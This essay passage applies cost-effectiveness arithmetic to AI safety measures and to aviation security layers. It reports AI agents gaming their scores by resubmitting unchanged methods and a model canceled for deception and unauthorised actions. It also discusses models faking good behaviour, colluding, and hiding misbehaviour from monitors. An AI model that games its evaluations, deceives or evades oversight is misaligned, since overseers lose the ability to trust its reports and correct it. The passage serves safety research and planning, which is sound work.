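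To rank the measures, an analyst would also have to estimate each route's share of the expected harm. Suppose better grading removes 30% of the harm from work that only looks good, and limits on communication remove 50% of the harm from drifting goals. If work that only looks good accounts for 60% of all the harm and drifting goals for 20%, better grading removes 18% of the total and the limits remove 10%. If those shares are reversed, better grading removes 6% and the limits remove 30%. The shares will probably change over time. Mallen regards work that only looks good as a substantial risk already, but expects seizure of control to become a serious threat only with much more capable AI.

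Mallen calls the analysis speculative and doesn't estimate these shares. The essay ends with percentages of research effort, including about 30% for preventing fitness-seeking and 15% for monitoring and restrictions. These percentages partly reflect how tractable and neglected each kind of work is, so an analyst can't copy them into an effect table as fractions of harm removed.

### Training away ten measurable failures

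Researchers have much better data on failures they can provoke in tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and then tried again.

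Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

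The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The gains carried over to the unseen benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to Petri, a tool designed to draw out bad behavior in simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected proposals for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because it compares the best of about 150 attempts with the average of people who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents beat the best human proposal on deception by only about 20%.

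In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The agent's training closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was trying to improve results on the same kind of Petri audit that produced these scores, so the two versions may differ more in other behavior.

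The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score, and excluded those attempts. The study is still good evidence that AI can cheaply reduce failures that people already know how to measure. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

### From fewer failures to less catastrophic harm

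If a model gives honest answers in 60% of test cases and training raises this to 94%, dishonest answers fall from 40% to 6%, so the training closes 85% of the gap. That figure belongs in an effect table only if the training also prevents 85% of catastrophic harm, which requires several other things to be true.

The tested behavior has to be one that could contribute to a catastrophe. Reducing sycophancy could plausibly help with work that only looks good, because an AI that agrees with everything is a poor judge of a safety plan, but it would do little to stop an AI from seizing control. Real incidents may also involve failures that haven't been tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the hacking incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is not among the ten failures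 that Chen and colleagues studied.

The benchmark also has to measure the behavior people care about. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three cases from the organization Arcadia Impact, warns that agents working to raise a score often miss the intent of the task.

The improvement has to last outside the test. Chen and colleagues trained models for half an hour and didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days.

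A safety measure also has to work on the rare, severe cases. A benchmark with 1,000 questions will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million tasks, so training could remove most of the common, mild lies and leave the dangerous ones in place.

The training also has to remove the cause of the behavior instead of hiding the behavior. Mallen worries that developers who repeatedly train against the misbehavior they can see will select for AIs that misbehave where nobody is looking. The measured failure rate would then fall while the danger grew, and developers would lose early warnings that might have persuaded them to slow down.

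An analyst can put some of these conditions into a rough formula:

fraction of harm removed = share of harm that depends on the behavior × measured fall in the behavior × share of the fall that carries over to dangerous situations

Suppose 40% of the harm from misaligned AI depends on deception, a training method cuts measured deception by 85%, and a quarter of that improvement carries over outside the tests. The method then removes 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.25, or 8.5%, of the harm. The invented company expects 10,000 deaths from misaligned AI each year, so the method would avert 850 of them, compared with 8,500 if the 85% applied to all the harm. If the company then trusts its AI with more work because of the good test results, and this raises the remaining harm by 10%, expected deaths come to 10,065 a year, slightly more than before the training.

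Only the 85% in this calculation resembles anything researchers have measured. The other figures are invented, and better benchmarks for deception wouldn't supply them.

### How developers argue about the remaining risk

Developers have begun to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the work behind Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and examined nine routes to catastrophe.

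In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) claimed strong evidence against routes that require the model to act reliably and avoid detection for a long time, and weaker evidence against routes that need only a single action. A comparison like this suggests where a new safety measure might do the most good, but not how much good it would do.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* has a more formal structure. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behavior almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do and whether the company would prevent that harm. This approach is close to the three-term formula.

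Anthropic gives its estimates in words rather than numbers. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It considers severe, unknown misalignment that affects nearly everything "very unlikely", but if that judgment is wrong, it thinks it is only "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining the company's oversight. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if it would have noticed it.

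None of the report's eight main claims quantifies the effect of any single measure. The claims about preventing harm cover monitoring, security, code review and other safeguards together. Bowman comes closer to isolating one safeguard by saying that, without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". This suggests that monitoring matters a great deal, but it doesn't show what fraction of the harm monitoring prevents.

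The verbal ratings, like the colors of a risk matrix, are also too coarse for ranking measures. If "likely" to prevent a catastrophe can mean anything from 80% to 95%, a measure could remove three-quarters of the remaining harm without changing the rating.

The ratings do change with the evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that four months later the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader can't tell from those words whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold.

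Outside reviewers can check some of this reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organization METR, had only Anthropic's internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That version is enough to test an argument's logic but not the data behind it.

METR had much more access for a separate review of the dangers of automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviews like this can make an overall rating more credible, but they would help more in choosing between measures if reviewers also asked how the rating would change without each safeguard.

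### Rough numbers or none

A company has to choose between safety measures whether or not it estimates their effects. If it spends $20 million on monitoring and nothing on better grading, it has acted as if monitoring were the better buy. Rough estimates at least let experts who disagree about a safety proposal find out whether they disagree about the route to catastrophe or about how well the measure works. Even very wide ranges can be enough to choose between two measures. If monitoring would remove between 5% and 50% of the harm, and an equally expensive measure would remove between 0.5% and 3%, monitoring is the better choice anywhere within those ranges.

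Skeptics can reply that the ranges are guesses, and that people tend to remember a number and forget the doubts around it, as officials did with the Reactor Safety Study. This is a good reason to keep such estimates out of public claims that a system is safe, but a weaker reason to keep them out of budget meetings, where the alternative is usually someone's unstated guess.

Developers might use AI agents to do alignment research and then combine the results into an overall estimate of safety. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this estimate could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

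The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains that separate studies share assumptions and methods, and that the agents share training data and weights. Their errors are therefore likely to coincide. If five independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If the tests share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

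A verbal rating of "low" depends on the same evidence, so avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the problem.

Errors in the estimates can change a ranking only if they favor some measures over others. If models hide misbehavior better than developers think, estimates of the harm prevented by monitoring and by training against observed failures are probably too high. The estimate for keeping a model off the internet may still be about right, because that measure doesn't depend on detecting misbehavior. An analyst with rough numbers can lower the first two estimates and see whether the ranking changes.

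## Measures that overlap or fail together

When the invented AI company added up the effects of three of its measures, it got a 130% reduction in harm from cyber misuse. It had counted some attacks two or three times, because more than one of the measures would have stopped them.

### Multiplying what is left

If measures work independently, each one removes its fraction of the harm that the others leave behind. The hacking filter leaves 20% of the harm from cyber misuse, the misuse filter leaves 70% of that, and weight security leaves 80% of what remains:

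0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112

The three measures therefore remove 88.8% of the harm. For any number of independent measures against one failure mode:

harm remaining = H × (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

H is the expected harm without any of the measures, and each f is the fraction that one measure would remove by itself.

A measure's marginal effect is the additional harm it prevents when added to the measures already in place. The hacking filter prevents 400 deaths a year by itself, 280 if the company already has the misuse filter, and 213 if it already has the other three measures.

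Marginal effects don't add up to the total either. The two filters together avert 430 deaths from cyber misuse. Removing only the misuse filter would allow 30 of these deaths, and removing only the hacking filter would allow 280. Either filter would avert the other 120 on its own. A manager who adds up the effects of dropping each filter in turn will therefore undercount what the pair achieves.

Overlap changes which measures the company should buy with its $70 million. The table gives the deaths each set averts under three assumptions. "Complete overlap" means the weaker measures against a failure mode stop only what the strongest one already stops.

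| Set of measures | Cost | Simple addition | Independent measures | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter, weight security, hacking filter | $65 million | 5,150 | 4,544 | 3,900 |
| Misuse filter, monitoring, hacking filter | $35 million | 5,075 | 4,934 | 4,900 |
| Weight security, monitoring | $70 million | 5,125 | 4,745 | 3,600 |
| All four | $85 million | 7,675 | 6,672 | 4,900 |

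The set that averted the most deaths under simple addition now averts the fewest of the three the company can afford. Weight security and the misuse filter both work against biological misuse, where together they remove 52% of the harm instead of 60%. Monitoring works mostly against misaligned AI, where neither filter has any effect. The set with monitoring, which the company would also get by buying in order of deaths averted per dollar, now averts 390 more deaths than the former best set and costs $30 million less.

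The company can make this choice without knowing exactly how its measures overlap. Unless some of them strengthen each other, the set with monitoring averts at least 4,900 deaths, and no other set within the budget can avert more than 5,125. Choosing the set with monitoring would therefore avert at most 225 fewer deaths than the best alternative, while choosing the set that previously ranked first could avert 1,000 fewer.

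The case for raising the budget to buy all four measures is less certain. If the measures are independent, adding weight security to the set with monitoring averts another 1,738 deaths, at about $29,000 each, but if they overlap completely, it averts none.

The formula also works for measures that aren't independent, as long as each fraction is a fraction of the harm that gets past the earlier measures. That fraction can differ a lot from the one found by testing the measure alone. A filter that catches 80% of dangerous requests in testing might catch only 20% of those that get past another filter, because these are the best disguised.

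### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, American regulators made airlines install hardened cockpit doors. The government also expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, from 33 to several thousand. In 2008, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared the two measures. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, used this formula:

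cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (fraction of risk removed × expected deaths per year without the measures)

By one estimate, hardened cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and remove 16.67% of the risk of another attack like 9/11, while air marshals cost $900 million a year and remove 1.67%. If such attacks would otherwise kill an average of 300 people a year, the doors save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each, and the marshals save five at $180 million each.

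The costs are fairly reliable. The marshals' budget was $719 million, and airlines estimated that they lost another $195 million a year by giving marshals free seats. The other numbers are mostly judgment. Stewart and Mueller assume that airport screening, intelligence and other measures before boarding remove half of the risk. They divide the other half equally among the doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and marshals, which gives 16.67% each. They then multiply the marshals' share by 0.1 because they assume that marshals are on one flight in ten. This is generous, since press reports put the figure below 5%. They get 300 deaths a year by assuming an attack like September 11 every ten years.

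The ranking depends on fewer assumptions than the individual results do, because the 50% and the 300 deaths affect both measures equally and cancel out. Marshals cost 22.5 times as much as doors and are on a tenth of flights, so each life they save costs 225 times as much. Even if marshals were the only measure that worked, and stopped every hijacking on the flights they were on, they would cost $30 million per life saved. Doors would cost more per life saved than that only if they removed less than about 0.44% of the risk.

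The weakness of this method is that it divides a fixed 100% of the risk among the measures, so it can't show how the value of one depends on the others. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, multiply the layers instead:

| Layer | Assumed chance of stopping a hijacking | Hijackings that get past this layer and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
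| 11 layers before boarding | 10% each | 31.4% |
| Passengers | 5% | 29.8% |
| Flight crew | 10% | 26.8% |
| Other armed officers who happen to be on board | 1% | 26.6% |
| Hardened cockpit door | 75% | 6.6% |

Stewart and Mueller then consider adding a secondary barrier, armed pilots or marshals. A secondary barrier is a lightweight gate that blocks the way to the cockpit while the door is open, for example when a pilot goes to the toilet. They assume the barrier would stop 75% of the remaining hijackings (5% of all attempts), armed pilots 25% (1.7% of all attempts), and marshals 10% (about 0.7% of all attempts).

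Air marshals would add much less protection if the government also put secondary barriers on every aircraft and doubled the number of armed pilots. With both measures in place, only 0.8% of hijackings would succeed, and marshals would reduce that by less than 0.1 percentage points, an eighth of their effect without those measures. Stewart and Mueller therefore suggest paying for both and cutting the marshals' funding by three-quarters. The cut would save $900 million a year, while the barriers would cost $13.5 million a year and the additional armed pilots $22 million.

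The paper also calculates how often terrorists would have to attack for each measure to be worth its cost, if a successful attack causes $50 billion in losses. The rate is once in 200 years for the barriers, once in 50 years for the armed pilots and more than twice a year for the marshals. The calculation uses the marshals' effect on all attempts, most of which would fail anyway. But the paper describes the rates as counting "otherwise successful" attacks, which a reader could easily take to mean attacks that would get past all the other layers.

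The paper also rounds the marshals' effect up to one point. Without the rounding, they would need about 3.6 attempts a year, with only one every four years getting past all the other measures. That is still far more often than American experience suggests, but it makes the marshals look less hopeless than the figure of "more than two attacks a year" does.

### Eighteen layers against a bomb

In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) apply the same method to a terrorist group's attempt to get a bomb on board with a passenger. They leave out cockpit doors, which don't help against bombs, and multiply the probabilities for 18 other layers. They estimate that 93.1% of attempts would fail.

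Each layer's marginal effect is how much the total falls when that layer is removed. Checkpoint screening, including document checks, contributes 3.5 percentage points, police and the FBI contribute 2.3, and air marshals contribute 0.07. The marginal effects add up to only about 23 points because most attempts would fail at several layers. An official who added them up might conclude that aviation security hardly works, but the whole system can be effective even if no single layer is important.

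The two largest effects come from factors other than security measures. Stewart and Mueller assume that 35% of bombs are defective and that half of aircraft survive an explosion. Without these two factors, about 21% of attempts would succeed instead of 7%. A government that judged its security by the absence of successful attacks would take credit for terrorists' mistakes and sturdy aircraft.

Marshals are also poor value against bombs. Stewart and Mueller assume a 15% yearly chance of an attempt and $25 billion in losses if it succeeds. Marshals cut the chance of success by 0.07 percentage points, which is then worth $2.6 million a year. Stewart and Mueller assign $105.5 million of the marshals' budget to stopping bombs, so each dollar buys about two cents of benefit. A very risk-averse government might still keep them.

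Stewart and Mueller describe the 93.1% as robust because changing the assumptions usually moves it by no more than four points. But if every layer before boarding were half as effective, the total would fall to 85.6% and the chance of a successful bombing would more than double, from 6.9% to 14.4%. When most attempts already fail, an analyst should look at how the remaining risk changes.

Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that the layers may not be fully independent. Passengers might hesitate to tackle an attacker if they expect a marshal to do it, which would make marshals less useful than the formula implies. Better screening could make marshals more useful, because they could more easily overpower attackers without guns. For most pairs of layers, though, assuming independence seems reasonable. For example, the 2018 paper notes that the presence of an air marshal on the plane doesn't affect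 canines.

### The door that kept the captain out

A measure against one failure mode can make another worse. Stewart and Mueller (2013) point out that if hijackers rushed into the cockpit while its hardened door was open, the door would then protect them from everyone else. In 2015, a hardened door protected a pilot who deliberately crashed his plane.

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf was cruising at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Within half a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The official French report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), describes the next ten minutes. The co-pilot kept the door locked and didn't answer air traffic controllers. The cockpit recorder picked up the entry buzzer, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, finally, violent blows.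 The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The door's lock had a safeguard for pilots who fall unconscious. The cabin crew could enter an emergency code, and the door would unlock after 15 seconds if nobody in the cockpit responded. But a pilot could override the code with a switch that disabled the keypad for five minutes at a time. The switch can keep out a hijacker who has the code, but it also lets a pilot lock out the rest of the crew.

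According to the BEA, the people who wrote the rules for these doors assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit and did not fully consider one from inside. Its report concludes that "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." The door removed one of the last chances to stop the co-pilot, but the report doesn't treat it as the cause of the crash. The co-pilot had symptoms of a serious mental illness, and pilot certification relied on pilots to report such problems themselves.

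In an effect table, hardened doors therefore need a negative entry for crashes that pilots cause deliberately. Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimate that the doors save 50 lives a year in the United States, so one additional crash with 150 deaths every three years would cancel the benefit. If attacks like September 11 would happen only once a century without new security, the doors save five lives a year, and one additional crash of that size every 30 years would be enough. The doors are probably still worth having, but by a smaller margin than $800,000 per life saved implies.

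BEA considered several new designs, including fingerprint locks and a key that a pilot could take out of the cockpit. It recommended none of them, because it judged that attacks by passengers remained the greater threat and that the designs would either weaken security or add cost with little security benefit.

The European Aviation Safety Agency proposed a cheaper measure: keeping two crew members in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant could open the door for a locked-out pilot. The strong doors make this rule more valuable, because a captain might have been able to force open an old one. The formula for independent layers misses such cases because it only lets one measure reduce the value of another. The rule also adds a risk by letting another person into the cockpit. It isn't a complete solution either, since some pilots have crashed deliberately with another pilot beside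 them.

### Failures with a common cause

Independent safety layers fail together only by coincidence. In a common-cause failure, one condition defeats several layers. In 2016, an airport employee in Somalia handed a laptop containing a bomb to a passenger who had already gone through the security checkpoint. The bomb went off, but the aircraft survived.

When Stewart and Mueller add such an accomplice to their model, five layers stop working, including the checkpoint and the bomb-sniffing dogs. The attacker's chance of success rises from about one in 15 to one in nine. The increase is fairly modest because the accomplice doesn't affect police work before the attack, passengers who fight back, or the quality of the bomb.

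The damage can be much greater when every layer has the same weakness. Suppose a company has three safeguards against a dangerous failure, and each one fails 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 1% of the time, someone has stolen an administrator's password and can switch off all three. The rest of the time, each safeguard fails independently with a probability of 9.1%, so each still fails 10% of the time overall. The chance that all three fail is:

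0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

That is almost 11 times what the chance would be if the safeguards were independent. The company couldn't detect the difference by testing them one at a time, because each would fail 10% of the time in both cases. It would have to test them together, or look for things they all depend on.

| Change to the three safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07% |
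| Add a fourth safeguard that fails 10% of the time and depends on the same password | 1.01% |
| Halve the chance that someone steals the password | 0.57% |
| Add an unrelated safeguard that fails 50% of the time | 0.54% |

A mediocre safeguard that lacks the shared weakness removes about eight times as much risk as a good safeguard that has it. A company that ranked safeguards by their individual test results would therefore choose the one that removes less risk.

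### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Defense in depth means having several protections, so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Nuclear plants, for example, combine reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans. People often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind relies on it to prevent misuse.

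How well this works for AI depends on whether the holes are in the same places. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which first appeared in 2025, examine seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly
- AI feedback, in which another model rates the answers using written principles
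- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner
- representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty and change them
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own
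- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers use the results to train a stronger one

Dung and Mai then ask which of these techniques could fail under each of seven conditions. The table regroups their answers by condition.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
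| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
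| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three techniques easiest to add to current models, and they share five weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have every weakness of human feedback, plus collusion. A developer who uses all three may therefore have much less protection than expected from three layers.

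Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair because the only weakness they clearly share is that good behavior may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, but know of no demonstration of debate in a state-of-the-art model.

They call the analysis exploratory, and its table and text disagree about two techniques. The table marks iterated amplification as safe from both deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text also lists extreme or sudden advances in AI as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear. These two techniques have the fewest weaknesses in the table, so correcting the table to match the text would make them look less impressive.

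Counting weaknesses has the same flaw as counting prevented failures. Representation engineering has only two of the seven weaknesses, but these could easily account for most of the danger. Two techniques that share a weakness also may not always fail together, because Dung and Mai count any condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing as a weakness.

An analyst could turn such a table into an estimate by multiplying failure rates within each condition and then averaging over the conditions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models learn to fake good behavior early. Two techniques each fail 80% of the time if this happens and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Each then fails 17% of the time overall, and someone who assumed independence would expect both to fail 0.17², or 2.9%, of the time. The correct figure is:

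(0.1 × 0.8²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 7.3%

Most of the remaining risk comes from the 10% of cases in which models fake good behavior. So the best third technique is one that works in those cases, even if it is worse than the others the rest of the time.

### When any one catastrophe is final

When there are several separate catastrophes and any one of them would be final, as human extinction would be, people have to survive them all. The overall chance of survival is then the product of the chances of surviving each, so raising the chance of surviving one is worth more when the chances of surviving the others are good. This is the opposite of what happens with layers of protection against a single danger, where each layer is worth less when the others are good.

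This can make the smaller-looking improvement the better one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The second adds eight times as many percentage points, but the first gives the better overall chance:

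9% × 40% = 3.6%

4% × 80% = 3.2%

The first project multiplies the chance of survival by 2.25, while the second only doubles it.

Elga and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a budget among several independent risks of this kind. They assume that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount, which they call the risk's addressability. Dividing the current chance of survival by the addressability gives a number they call complacency. A risk with low complacency deserves more money, either because people are unlikely to survive it or because money helps a lot. The best division of a budget T among the k risks worth funding is:

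spending on a risk = T/k + (average complacency of the k risks − complacency of this risk)

To find k, an analyst lists the risks from the lowest complacency to the highest and includes as many as possible without making anyone's spending negative. The remaining risks get nothing. An invented example with a budget of $100 million shows how this works:

| | Risk X | Risk Y | Risk Z |
|---|---|---|---|
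| Current chance of survival | 30% | 54% | 80% |
| Gain from spending the whole $100 million | 30 points | 36 points | 10 points |
| Complacency | $100 million | $150 million | $800 million |
| Best spending | $75 million | $25 million | $0 |

X and Y have an average complacency of $125 million. X therefore gets $75 million ($50 million plus $25 million), and Y gets $25 million ($50 million minus $25 million). This raises the chance of surviving all three from 13.0% to 26.5%. An even split would raise it to only 22.0%, and spending everything on Y, which offers the most percentage points per dollar, to 21.6%.

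Elga and colleagues ran two online experiments, with a total of 2,072 American participants, to test whether people choose well in such cases. Each participant played the director of an organization with $100 million to divide among three risks, and solved six such problems drawn from a set of 120. In the first experiment, 783 people read how much the money would reduce the chance of each disaster, and they divided it too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but not enough extra to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

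The second experiment tested whether a clearer description would help. One group of 797 people read about chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. Another group of 492 also saw how many times larger each chance of survival would become if that risk got the whole budget. Neither group did noticeably better. The extra number may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups. The results include only people who passed.

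The participants were members of the public working on abstract problems, so government officials or risk analysts might do better. Elga and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume every dollar helps equally. They advise showing decision-makers a few complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of projects with separate effects. This would also help when safeguards overlap, because the invented AI company could compare its sets of measures correctly only after calculating the total for each set.

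For most safety budgets, however, multiplying chances of survival makes little difference. The value of an extra percentage point of survival is inversely proportional to the current chance of surviving that risk. A point is worth ten times as much at 4% as at 40%, but less than 1% more at 99% than at 99.9%. Even with survival chances of 80% and 95%, a point added to the lower one is worth only 19% more, which is much smaller than the errors in most estimates of catastrophic risk.

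Adding small risks together is also nearly accurate. If three independent catastrophes have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, the chance of at least one is 5.9%, compared with 6% by addition. An analyst can therefore usually rank measures against separate dangers by how much each lowers the probability of catastrophe per dollar.

Small yearly risks can add up, though. A 1% chance of extinction each year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century, while a 0.1% chance leaves 90%. An extra percentage point of survival over the century is then worth about two and a half times as much against the larger risk as against the smaller one. The rule therefore matters more for plans that cover a century than for next year's budget.

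## What a measure costs and how others respond

The hypothetical AI company budgeted $20 million a year to monitor its AI agents. A budget like that usually covers staff and software, but a safety measure can also use computing power, make a system less useful and delay its release. Other people may react to the measure in ways that undo some or all of its benefit.

### Putting different costs in one unit

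Analysts usually compare different costs by converting them into money, estimating what the company would have gained without the measure. For example, a company's monitors might need 20% as much computing power as the agents they watch, the share that OpenAI reported for its own monitoring. The monitors might also stop some harmless work, and testing them might delay new models.

| Kind of cost | Estimate | Cost per year |
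|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff and software | $20 million |
| Computing power | 20% of the $100 million spent on running the agents | $20 million |
| Lost usefulness | 0.5% of the agents' work, which is worth $2 billion | $10 million |
| Delay | Two new models, each a week late, at $10 million a week | $20 million |

The full cost is $70 million, so monitoring averts 36 expected deaths per million dollars instead of 126. That would move it from second place to last among the company's four measures, but the comparison is unfair until the company counts the same kinds of cost for the other three. The misuse filter, for example, will refuse some harmless requests. At the Transportation Department's price, monitoring is still worth far more than $70 million.

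The computing power a safety measure uses can cost a company more than it pays to run the chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reports that demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it had available. A company with such a shortage loses sales or research when it moves chips to monitoring, and that loss may exceed the cost of running the chips. If monitoring delays a new model only because it takes chips away from research, the lost computing power and the delay are the same cost, and analysts should count it only once.

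A developer that cares more about staying ahead than about revenue could measure the time it loses to a safety measure. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Buck Shlegeris suggests comparing a developer's rate of progress with the rate it would reach if it ignored the danger from its own AI. At a 20% slowdown, a year's progress takes 15 months. Losing 20% of its computing power for research would probably delay it less. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, that loss would slow research by about 11%.

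Some safety measures also delay other safety work. After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research that let them run code or use tools with internet access. In August 2026, many of these projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company was moving its safety and alignment research first, which is a sensible way to limit the delay.

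### A release that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice in September 2026, when it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray (2026), the company had found that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and customers could keep using it. The cost of canceling GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore the value of its improvement over GPT-6 Astra for as long as customers had to wait for an acceptable successor. If the improvement were worth $100 million a month and the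 wait lasted two months, the cost would be $200 million. At $14.2 million per death prevented, canceling the release would be worthwhile if it averted about 14 expected deaths.

The benefit needs the same comparison, because GPT-6 Astra may cause harm too. Canceling its successor prevents only the additional harm the successor would have caused. It also leaves in place any danger from using the newer model inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate measures for each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

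Beaumont (2026) writes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. This persistence seems to have made the model both more useful and more dangerous. Training a model to give up sooner might make it safer, but customers would lose some of the persistence they were paying for.

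### Spending a hundred times as much on a few tasks

An expensive measure may be affordable if a company uses it only where the danger is greatest. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen considers making 0.1% of an AI system's actions cost 100 times as much as usual. If the other actions cost the same as before, the total cost is:

(0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × 100) = 1.099

The whole system becomes about 10% more expensive, and the extra money could pay for more checking while the AI works or for a slower, more thoroughly vetted model. This weakens the usual objection that any company that pays for expensive safety will lose to competitors that don't.

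Gooen suggests two ways to separate critical tasks from the rest. Companies could identify the obvious ones, such as developing and releasing advanced AI models or moving a large corporate database. They could also redesign their work so that only a few agents do critical tasks, much as firms give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit requests.

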